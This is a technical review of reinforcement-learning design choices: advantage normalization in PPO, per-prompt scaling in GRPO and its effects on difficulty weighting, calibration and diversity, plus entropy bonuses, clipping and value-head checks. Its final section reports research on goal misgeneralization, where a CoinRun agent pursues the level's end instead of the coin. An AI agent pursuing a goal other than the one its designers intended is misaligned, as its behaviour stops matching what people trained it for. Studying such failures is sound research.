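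Normalizing advantages in each minibatch improved performance when the settings were tuned separately for each task. It also increased sensitivity, which Adkins and colleagues define as the gap between that tuned score and the score of the best single combination of settings for all tasks. The tuned score rose by more than the gap did, so the best single combination must also have scored higher. The increased sensitivity therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that normalization makes tuning easier, because a developer who never tunes for individual tasks would still have benefited.

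Dividing by a percentile range, with or without DreamerV3's lower limit, also raised the tuned score, but it widened the gap by more, so the best single combination of settings did worse than without normalization. Because the study varied four settings together, it does not show whether the entropy coefficient in particular became easier to choose.

Other experiments found less benefit. Hsu and colleagues tested PPO on eight MuJoCo tasks, with ten runs each, and found that normalization helped on some and hurt on others. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model without a critic, found no significant difference between minibatch normalization, separate normalization for each prompt and no normalization.

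The clearest harm was in a navigation task. Wijmans, Essa and Batra (2020), in *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget*, trained PPO agents to reach a given point in simulated houses, then tested them in houses they had not seen. The score counts successful episodes and gives more credit for shorter paths, with a maximum of 100. These are the results for a small image network in one of two collections of houses, with 95% intervals from five runs:

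| Camera | PPO settings | With normalization | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | Clip range 0.1, 6 minibatches | 25.2 ± 1.8 | 25.4 ± 2.4 |
| Color | Clip range 0.2, 2 minibatches | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 37.6 ± 1.8 |
| Color and depth | Clip range 0.1, 6 minibatches | 46.8 ± 2.1 | 54.8 ± 2.4 |
| Color and depth | Clip range 0.2, 2 minibatches | 45.9 ± 26.0 | 60.9 ± 1.8 |
| Depth | Clip range 0.1, 6 minibatches | 57.0 ± 0.8 | 61.8 ± 1.2 |
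| Depth | Clip range 0.2, 2 minibatches | 65.9 ± 0.5 | 66.5 ± 1.1 |

With a larger image network, normalization made no significant difference to the best score, but performance sometimes collapsed suddenly before recovering. The complete failure in the second row came with only two minibatches per pass, so noisy statistics from small minibatches are unlikely to be the main cause. Wijmans and colleagues recommend leaving normalization out, suggesting that a technique suited to one game with one goal may not transfer to training across many houses and goals.

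## What changes when advantages are scaled separately for each prompt?

Scaling advantages separately for each prompt gives extra weight to prompts that a language model almost always fails or almost always solves. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, the best answer to each prompt stays the same, but the model may make different compromises between prompts. With other kinds of reward, the scaling can also change which answer training favors.

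The main example is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. If the $G$ answers to a prompt have rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the usual version gives every token in answer $i$ the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group. The group mean takes the place of a critic, so the scaling can't affect a value network or reach the actor through shared weights. Any effect of the division on the trained model comes from the actor's own update.

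If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the advantages depend only on the share $\hat p$ of right answers in the group. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) works them out as $\sqrt{(1-\hat p)/\hat p}$ for a right answer and $-\sqrt{\hat p/(1-\hat p)}$ for a wrong one. With one right answer out of eight, the right answer has an advantage of $+2.65$ and each wrong one has $-0.38$. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

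### From success rate to arcsine

Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. In a very large group, the mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Subtracting the mean has no effect on the average update, so the expected update for an answer $y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

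Without the division, it would be $\nabla_\theta\, p$, and the actor would climb the success rate itself. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that the actor instead climbs

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p},$$

whose derivative with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This function always increases with $p$, but it is steepest near 0 and 1.

Real groups are finite, and small ones weaken the effect considerably. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO still climbs an increasing function of $p$ at any group size, though the function is different. The weight on $\nabla_\theta\, p$ for groups of eight comes from averaging over the possible numbers of right answers:

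| Success rate | Weight in a very large group | Weight in groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2.6 |

Success rates of 0.9 and 0.99 get the same weights as 0.1 and 0.01. At a success rate of 0.01, about 92% of groups of eight contain no right answer and contribute nothing. When a group contains exactly one right answer, that answer's advantage is $\sqrt{7}\approx 2.65$, however rare right answers are. With groups of 64, the weight at 0.01 rises to 6.7. With groups of two or three, every group that contains both right and wrong answers has the same standard deviation, so dividing by it only changes the step size.

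### Compromises between prompts

For right-or-wrong rewards, scaling advantages separately for each prompt only changes how much weight each prompt gets. Because the prompts share a network, these weights affect which prompt takes priority when improving on one makes the model worse at another.

Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant by Liu and colleagues, leaves out the division for this reason. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports that Liu and colleagues interpret the division as a bias related to question difficulty. Dr. GRPO also removes a separate adjustment for answer length, which Liu and colleagues found made models write longer answers.

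Suppose a model can solve problems by method A or method B, and one shared parameter sets how often it uses each. It has two problems to learn from:

| | Success on the easier problem | Success on the harder problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always method A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.300 |
| Always method B | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.355 |
| Method A 45% of the time | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.330 |

Plain training moves toward method B, which has the higher average. GRPO with very large groups settles on the mixture in the last row, because the harder problem gets more weight when the model almost never solves it. More data would not correct this. With groups of eight, the extra weight is too small to matter, and GRPO also moves toward method B. With 64 answers per group, it mixes the methods again.

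Whether extra weight on hard prompts is a bias depends on the training goal. *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) lets a model try again after a wrong answer and aims to minimize the expected number of failed attempts. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, that number is $1/p - 1$, and its gradient gives a prompt a weight of $1/p^2$. The weight is 4 at $p = 0.5$ and 100 at $p = 0.1$, which favors hard prompts much more strongly than GRPO's division does. Dao and colleagues keep the division and find that, in the limit of many attempts, it gives harder prompts more weight without changing the direction of each prompt's gradient. But GRPO also gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always solves, which doesn't fit the goal of minimizing failed attempts.

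### Overconfident forecasts

The best answer stays the same if the divisor is unrelated to the outcome that determines the rewards. In forecasting the two are related, so GRPO trains a model to give the wrong probabilities.

Bereket and Leskovec train models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no event. Every forecast in the group is scored against the same outcome. A forecast $x$ scores $\log x$ if the event happens and $\log(1-x)$ if it doesn't. If the true probability is $p$, the forecast $x = p$ has the best average score, so plain training should produce accurate probabilities.

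To see what the division does, suppose all the forecasts in a group are close to $x$. Raising a forecast by a small amount $\delta$ changes its score by $\delta/x$ if the event happens and by $-\delta/(1-x)$ if it doesn't. The average change is

$$\delta\left(\frac{p}{x} - \frac{1-p}{1-x}\right),$$

which is zero at $x = p$. A forecast of 0.9 loses much more when the event fails to happen than it gains when the event happens, and this difference keeps the model from being overconfident.

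Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. When the event happens, the spread of scores in the group is proportional to $1/x$, and when it doesn't, the spread is proportional to $1/(1-x)$. These are the same factors that made the gains and losses unequal. Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which a forecast exceeds the group's mean forecast. Its normalized advantage is $+z$ if the event happens and $-z$ if it doesn't, for an average of

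$$(2p-1)\,z.$$

The average advantage no longer depends on the current forecast $x$. If the true probability is 0.7, higher forecasts have a positive average advantage of $0.4z$ even when the group is already predicting 0.9, so training keeps raising the forecast as far as possible. For events with a probability below 0.5, it keeps lowering the forecast. The same would happen with any score that is better for higher forecasts when the event happens and for lower forecasts when it doesn't.

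Bereket and Leskovec derive a more general approximation that weights the two outcomes by $1/\sigma_1$ and $1/\sigma_0$, the inverse spreads of scores when the event does and doesn't happen. They also estimate the advantages by simulation, and find that dividing by the spread does little harm when a policy spreads its forecasts evenly. The distortion appears as the forecasts concentrate around the true probability, and grows as those forecasts become more extreme.

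The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. A minimal model chose a forecast between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category. After training with GRPO, it forecast 0.01 for every category with a true probability below 0.5 and 0.99 for every category above 0.5. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation produced accurate probabilities. So did PPO and RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group and does not divide.

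In the second experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on results from a large genetics experiment. The model had to predict whether disrupting one gene would have a strong effect on a given pattern of gene activity. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
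|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

Accuracy here only measures whether the forecast is on the correct side of 0.5, so a developer who looked at accuracy alone would miss the problem. GRPO was also worse at ranking likely events above unlikely ones on the gene data, scoring 0.69 compared with 0.72 for the other methods, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing GRPO with and without the division isolates the cause well, because nothing else changes. PPO's clipping did not distort the forecasts, even with a clip range of only 0.001 on the artificial data.

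### Frequent wins and noisy scores

A reward model usually gives graded scores, and the division can then change which answer is preferred without any shared outcome. With two answers per prompt, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives $+1$ to the higher reward and $-1$ to the lower one, whatever the gap between them. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that the objective then depends on how often one answer beats another, not on their average rewards.

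For example, suppose answer A always gets a reward of 0.5, while answer B gets 0.6 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.42. Training favors A without per-prompt scaling, but with scaling and two answers per group it favors B, because B gets the higher reward in 70% of their comparisons.

The division also changes the balance between the reward and a penalty for departing from a reference model. Suppose answer A always gets a higher reward than answer B, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the penalty's coefficient is 0.1. In the formula Vojnovic and Yun derive for groups of two, A's probability settles at 0.95 whether its reward is higher by 0.01 or by 10. Without the division, a difference of 0.01 would raise A's probability only to 0.51.

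This sensitivity to small differences makes noise in a reward model more harmful. If eight answers are equally good but their scores vary slightly by chance, the division makes their advantages as large as if the answers really differed in quality. A program that checks answers without error gives all eight the same reward, so their advantages are zero. With a noisy reward model, the problem should therefore grow as training makes the answers more alike.

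### When answers affect each other's rewards

Some developers encourage varied answers by giving each answer a bonus for differing from the others in its group. Each answer then affects the others' rewards as well as its own. Subtracting the group mean is no longer harmless, because an ordinary baseline must not depend on the answer it helps to score, and the others' rewards now do.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that this changes the objective even without the division. The true gradient gives an answer credit for its own reward plus its effect on the rewards of the other answers. GRPO multiplies that effect by $-1/(G-1)$ instead of 1, so an answer that helps the others loses credit for doing so. For a bonus based on differences between pairs of answers, the share that remains in the update is

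$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}.$$

Subtracting the mean preserves none of the bonus for being different in groups of two answers, one third of it in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight. In a group of two, both answers get the same bonus, so the subtraction cancels it. In larger groups, at most half of the bonus remains.

Gao and colleagues tested whether training ends where the theory predicts by having the language model Qwen3.5-9B choose among four options by writing a single letter. The options had fixed rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a diversity bonus. Because each answer was a single letter, they could read the model's exact probabilities instead of estimating them from samples. In all 12 runs for which they had a formula, none of which used division, the total absolute error across the options was at most 0.018.

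They calculated the fixed points with the division numerically, then trained the model to check them. The table gives the probability of the best option when the diversity bonus has a coefficient of 1:

| | Groups of four | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that maximizes the reward | 0.538 | 0.538 |
| Prediction for GRPO without division | 0.875 | 0.792 |
| Prediction for GRPO with division | 0.686 | 0.713 |
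| Trained 9B model with division | 0.695 | 0.717 |

Subtracting the mean causes most of the loss of diversity. The division recovers some of it here, moving the fixed point by up to 0.19, but not reliably. In groups of six, the predicted probability is almost the same with the division (0.814) as without it (0.813).

The division did slight harm in a more realistic task, where the model answered survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The reward encouraged it to reproduce the range of answers that people there had given. The squared error was 0.197 before training. With groups of four, it rose to 0.207 with the division and fell to 0.181 without it. With groups of two, the model collapsed onto the majority answer under GRPO, and the error was about 0.5 with or without the division.

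As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose crediting each answer for its effect on the whole group's reward. Their method, Team-GRPO, reduced the error to 0.074 with groups of four and 0.081 with groups of two. They also show that if the bonus depends on both an answer's quality and its distance from the others, GRPO with more than two answers per group generally does not follow the gradient of any function. Team-GRPO avoids this because it follows the gradient of the group's average reward.

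### The case for an adaptive step size

The best theoretical defense of dividing by the standard deviation is that it sets a suitable step size for each prompt. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a prompt's gradient is small when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. The curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes, is also small there. A standard rule in optimization is to take larger steps where curvature is low, and the division does this.

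Ge and colleagues show that within a suitable distance of the current policy, the curvature is at most proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which matches GRPO's divisor. At the current policy itself, the curvature is at most proportional to the full variance, $p(1-p)$, but dividing by the variance would not account for the higher curvature that a large step can reach.

Suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds of a right answer, and let $p$ be the success rate. The plain update to that parameter is $p(1-p)$, and the normalized update is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If the step sizes are adjusted so that both methods move equally fast at $p = 0.5$, plain training takes about 2.7 times as long to raise the success rate from 0.01 to 0.5. Both methods move toward $p = 1$, so in this case dividing by the standard deviation changes only how quickly the model learns.

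Ge and colleagues prove a better convergence bound for GRPO than for the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of rewards, under assumptions that include exact gradients and one correct answer per prompt. The bound is better if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. This is easy to satisfy, since the highest possible value is 0.5. However, a better upper bound on training time does not guarantee faster training in practice.

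The proof also assumes that the gradients of different prompts are orthogonal, so learning from one prompt never helps or hurts another. The difficulty bias is harmless under this assumption, because the policy never has to trade performance on one prompt for performance on another. The objection concerns cases where prompts do affect each other, which the proof doesn't cover. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Ge and colleagues found that the gradients were nearly orthogonal at the start of training but became less so later. This suggests that the division is safest early in training.

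They compared three versions of training on that model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. All three subtracted each prompt's own mean, and they differed only in the divisor. These are the final accuracies, in percent, with standard deviations from three runs:

| Divisor | Easier grade-school problems | Harder grade-school problems | MATH level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt's standard deviation | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 |
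| Standard deviation of the minibatch | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 |
| None | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

Scaling by prompt did best on all three sets, even though every version used the learning rate that worked best without division. The difference appeared after about 100 steps, once success rates had begun to vary more between prompts. This matches the theory, since the divisor can only help to distinguish prompts whose standard deviations differ.

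The benefit of scaling by prompt disappeared in a three-run experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of its training problems. Accuracy on those problems was 85.9% with scaling by prompt, 85.4% with scaling by minibatch and 86.1% with no division, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.6 points. Most groups contained only right answers, and the remaining prompts had similar success rates. With eight answers per group, the division could make one prompt count at most 1.5 times as much as another. When the same model trained on harder problems, scaling by prompt scored about 6 points higher than no division on a separate competition test, but that comparison had only one run per method.

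### Keeping the plain objective

*REINFORCE++* normalizes over a large batch because a small group's standard deviation depends heavily on the same answers it scales, which biases the update. In a group of eight, a right answer gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only right one and 1.73 if one other answer is also right. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be 0.875 and 0.75, so most of the difference comes from the divisor.

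A batch-wide divisor gives every prompt the same scale, so it does not create the difficulty bias. It should also prevent the overconfidence that Bereket and Leskovec found, because in a large batch the same divisor applies whether or not an event happens, which preserves the larger penalty for a confident mistake. A batch-wide divisor would not restore a diversity bonus that the group mean has removed. It did worse than scaling by prompt in the 1.5B experiment, so avoiding the bias may mean giving up some speed.

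Ge and colleagues propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that keeps the separate step sizes without changing the objective. It selects each prompt with a probability proportional to its standard deviation, then divides by that standard deviation as usual. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update points in the direction of the plain gradient. In practice, the cancellation is only approximate because the algorithm has to estimate the standard deviations from earlier groups of eight answers.

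In the 7B experiment, where the choice of divisor made no clear difference, IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, one point more than training without division. Its lead was largest early on, about 3.5 points at step 50. Much of this benefit probably comes from selecting better prompts, because IS-GRPO rarely uses problems that the model always solves or always fails.

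## How large are these effects in trained agents, and can value estimates reveal them?

In the large studies of PPO on simulated robots, an entropy bonus and advantage normalization usually made little difference to the score. Removing the clip lowered the score only slightly on most tasks once other settings were retuned. No study appears to have measured how far the three together move a trained policy from the one that maximizes plain return. A critic's predictions can help estimate this shift, but only when combined with measured returns.

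### The 2020 study of 250,000 agents

For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, researchers at Google built a PPO-type agent with more than 50 adjustable design choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They grouped related choices and, for each group, drew 2,000 or 4,000 random combinations per robot, left everything else at a default and trained three agents with each combination. They compared settings by the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the score a developer could expect from the best of 20 random combinations.

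Clip ranges of 0.2 and 0.3 did reasonably well on every robot, although 0.1 or 0.5 did better on some. Limiting policy change mattered more than the exact size of the limit. The plain policy gradient did worse on all five robots, probably because it works poorly with several passes over the same batch.

The entropy bonus had no clear benefit on four of the five robots, and neither did KL penalties. On the fifth, HalfCheetah, requiring a minimum entropy helped, but the level of that minimum hardly mattered. The researchers suspect that the benefit came early in training, before the algorithm had adjusted the weight on entropy from its initial value of 1, which is high compared with the 0.01 used in PPO's Atari runs. If so, entropy improved the course of training more than it improved the final policy. The researchers also suggest that a well-chosen initial policy already explores enough to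 make the bonus redundant. Shrinking the initial weights of the actor's last layer raised performance on Humanoid by 66%, a larger effect than they report for entropy or normalization on any robot.

The study's score was an average over evaluations throughout training, so it depended on how fast the agent learned as well as how good the final policy was. An addition that speeds up learning but lowers the final return could therefore look harmless. The entropy experiments also used unnormalized advantages, and the normalization experiments had no entropy bonus, so the study could not detect the effect of normalization on the temperature, which occurs only when both are used.

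### Removing the clip

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, asked why PPO outperforms its predecessor TRPO. They found nine features in the standard PPO code that its paper barely mentions or omits, such as reward scaling, a special weight initialization and a falling learning rate. They then trained PPO and TRPO with and without such features, along with a version of PPO that has the features but no clip. Each score comes from at least 80 agents, with a 95% interval in brackets:

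| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 (3,157–3,426) | 2,513 (2,391–2,632) | 806 (785–827) |
| PPO without the extra features | 2,735 (2,602–2,866) | 2,142 (2,008–2,279) | 674 (656–695) |
| PPO without the clip | 2,867 (2,701–3,024) | 2,371 (2,316–2,424) | 831 (798–869) |
| TRPO | 2,791 (2,709–2,873) | 2,043 (1,948–2,136) | 586 (576–596) |
| TRPO with the extra features | 3,050 (2,976–3,126) | 2,466 (2,381–2,549) | 1,030 (979–1,083) |

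Without the clip, PPO's score was 13% lower on Walker2d, 6% lower on Hopper and 3% higher on Humanoid. Only the Walker2d difference is clearly larger than the uncertainty. Removing the extra features while keeping the clip lowered PPO's score by 15% to 17% on all three tasks.

This seems to contradict Schulman and colleagues, who found that PPO without the clip did worse than a random policy. The learning rate may explain the difference. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the version without the clip separately, and the best learning rates for its actor were 5 to 7.5 times lower than for ordinary PPO. Smaller steps also keep the policy close to the one that collected the data, so they can partly replace the clip.

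Because of the tuning, the comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the clip. The version without clipping used a nonzero entropy coefficient on every task, while ordinary PPO used no entropy bonus, and the two versions estimated advantages differently. Engstrom and colleagues did not test the entropy bonus or advantage normalization separately.

In measurements on Humanoid, the largest probability ratio in the batch regularly exceeded the clipping limit of 1.2, even though the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small.

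### When the surrogate rises and the return falls

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) directly tested whether the surrogate objective is a good guide to return during training, which cannot be judged from a score. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, they took policies from different stages of PPO and TRPO training and moved the parameters along the algorithm's chosen update. At each point they calculated the surrogate and the true reward, using up to a million state-action pairs.

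Early in training, updates raised both the surrogate objective and the true reward. Later, they often raised the surrogate while lowering the true reward. Much larger batches made the two agree more closely for TRPO, but for PPO the true reward still fell along the update direction, so sampling noise can't be the whole explanation. Yet the agents' rewards kept improving over training as a whole, which Ilyas and colleagues leave unexplained.

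The entropy coefficient was zero in all these runs, so the mismatch did not come from an entropy bonus. Advantage normalization probably doesn't explain the difference between the algorithms either, since the paper gives both objectives with normalized advantages. PPO's clipped objective could explain it, but PPO also scaled and clipped its rewards, and TRPO did not. Clipping rewards can also make training favor something other than the true reward.

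The same paper shows that a critic can help train an actor while predicting its returns poorly. On Walker2d states that the critic had not trained on, its predictions closely matched targets computed the same way as those used in training, but differed from the true returns by about 50%. These targets depend partly on the critic's earlier predictions, so a low critic loss does not establish that the critic predicts returns well. The critic was still useful for training, since agents trained without any baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

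### Studies since 2020

More recent work has not filled the gaps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still relies on the studies from 2020, and concludes from them that the implementation is part of the algorithm. In 2024, Tan and colleagues tuned 11 PPO hyperparameters with 600 trials per task, but their experiments then varied how PPO applies its updates rather than the entropy bonus, clipping or advantage normalization.

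*Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) compares PPO with entropy coefficients of 0.001 and 0 on a simulated leg and a simulated dog. Both settings use a clip range of 0.2 and normalized advantages, so the comparison can isolate the effect of the entropy bonus. The paper also distinguishes the entropy of the actor's raw output from that of the action the robot executes. This distinction matters when the code squashes the output into a range such as −1 to 1. A very wide distribution has high entropy before squashing, but afterward most of its probability lies close to the two ends of the range. A bonus on the raw output can therefore reward extreme actions rather than varied ones.

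*Adaptive Grid Refinement for Optimal Feedback Control* (2026) reports a smaller ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one component. PPO trained more stably with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 than with larger ones, and a clip range of 0.2 worked acceptably, but these results come from a single control problem, which is too little to generalize from.

A constant entropy bonus can have a more obvious effect in language models. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) found that entropy grew out of control partway through training when the coefficient stayed fixed. The model's answers became longer and repeated the same reasoning without scoring any better. Adjusting the coefficient during training prevented this.

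### Checking a value head

The value head is the part of the network that outputs the critic's prediction. One can test it by starting many episodes from the same state, letting the actor sample actions as it did in training, and comparing the average discounted return with the prediction. Both must be in the same units. Standard PPO code divides rewards by a running standard deviation and then clips them. Clipping, unlike the division, can't be reversed, so the measured return should use rewards processed in the same way. A time limit can also make the measured return omit rewards that the prediction includes.

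If the numbers agree, the critic is accurate for that policy and state. They would also agree if an entropy bonus had moved the policy away from the best one. A second measurement helps here: the return when the same actor always takes its most probable action. These are the results for the start of the two-route task, with a temperature of 0.1 wherever there is entropy:

| Training | Critic's prediction | Return with sampled actions | Return with most probable actions | Best possible return |
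|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entropy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Entropy in the actor's loss | 0.973 | 0.973 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Same, with one later reward raised to 1.05 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.050 |
| Entropy also in the critic | 1.090 | 0.940 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

In the second row, the gap in return between sampling actions and taking the most probable ones equals the return lost to the bonus. In the third, the gap is only 0.005, although the policy's return is 0.055 lower than it could be. The bonus has made route A the actor's most probable choice, and switching off the randomness after training does not change that. The comparison therefore measures how much return is lost by acting randomly now, but not how randomness affected what the actor learned.

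Taking the most probable action can also lower the return for reasons unrelated to the training objective. For example, an agent that can't distinguish two situations may need to act randomly in both. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends evaluating without exploration noise only where that makes sense for the policy.

In the last row, the prediction exceeds the measured return because the critic is soft. To check this, one can record $-\tau\log\pi(a_t|s_t)$ along the sampled episodes, discount it like reward and subtract the average total from the prediction. (For a soft action value, the sum should start at the next state.) Here the total is 0.150, and subtracting it leaves 0.940, which matches the measured return. When the two match, entropy explains the inflated prediction, though not necessarily the agent's choices. Otherwise, the critic may be inaccurate or still reflect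 an earlier temperature.

A state value alone can't show which action the critic favors. For that, one can force each action once, let the actor continue as usual and measure the average return. Subtracting the state's value gives the advantages. Where training has stopped under an actor-only bonus, they should satisfy the fixed-point condition from the tabular case,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = \tau\big(\log\pi(a|s) + H(s)\big).$$

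In the two-route task, the quantity in brackets is 0.269 for route A and −0.731 for route B. The advantages are 0.027 and −0.073, so both routes give $\tau = 0.1$. For a neural network, one could plot advantages against this quantity for many states and read the temperature from the slope. With normalized advantages, the slope should be close to the entropy coefficient times $\sigma$. If the policy has stopped changing, a slope near this value would be good evidence that the bonus is holding it in place. If the actor is still learning, the slope can be positive without any bonus, because the actor can also give better actions higher probabilities.

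### Retraining without one addition

The most direct test is to retrain with one addition removed. A change in return would show that the addition matters under those settings, but not whether it changed the fixed point or only the path training took to reach it. Continuing to train the finished policy without the addition can distinguish the two. If the entropy bonus was keeping the policy at its fixed point, the policy should start to change again. In the two-route task, the probability of route A would rise from 0.731 toward 1.

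When there is an entropy bonus, removing advantage normalization also changes the temperature. Replacing the entropy coefficient $c$ with $c\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the typical standard deviation of the advantages, keeps the temperature about the same. Because the three additions can interact in this way, a full test needs all eight combinations of them, with the learning rate tuned for each.

Such a test would need many agents. With at least 80 agents on Walker2d, Engstrom and colleagues' interval for PPO was about 4% on either side of the mean. If the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of agents, the interval with five agents would be about 16% on either side. A typical experiment could therefore fail to detect an addition that lowers the return by 5%.

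### Do actors and critics learn different goals?

There is one clear case of an actor and critic disagreeing in a trained agent. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave the only reward and was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization: the agent remains capable in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal. (An earlier version of the paper used the term "objective robustness failure".)

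They then examined the critic's predictions for 950 images from different parts of the levels. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. In another test, they let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value reaching the wall and the actor had learned to move right.

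The conclusion fits the behavior, but the actor and critic could disagree even if they had the same objective in training. Touching the coin ended the episode, so the agent never went past the wall during training. Near the wall, the critic correctly predicted a high return and the actor correctly moved toward the coin. PPO reinforces actions that lead to states with higher predicted returns, but only from states the agent visits during training, so no update could discourage going past the wall or encourage turning back. After training, the actor doesn't use the critic's predictions to choose actions.

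The agent had an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and a clip range of 0.2, but Langosco and colleagues report no test that varied either. An entropy bonus is an unlikely cause, because it makes behavior more random and this behavior occurred every time. Separate networks can't be the cause, because the actor and critic shared most of their network. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that an actor and critic with separate networks specialize in different information about the environment. They can therefore generalize differently even if both work well on the training levels.

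More varied training data should reduce a mismatch caused by limited data, but not one caused by a constant entropy bonus. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past it. A maze task in which the agent had to find cheese required more variation. The agent kept heading for the upper right corner until the cheese appeared across quite a large region. The choice of training levels also mattered in the grid-world experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Agents trained on randomly generated levels pursued the wrong goal in new ones. Methods that choose levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible one, were more robust.

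The CoinRun result with 2% random coins describes the agent's behavior. Langosco and colleagues do not report whether the critic also began to value the coin or whether the actor and critic then agreed at the wall.
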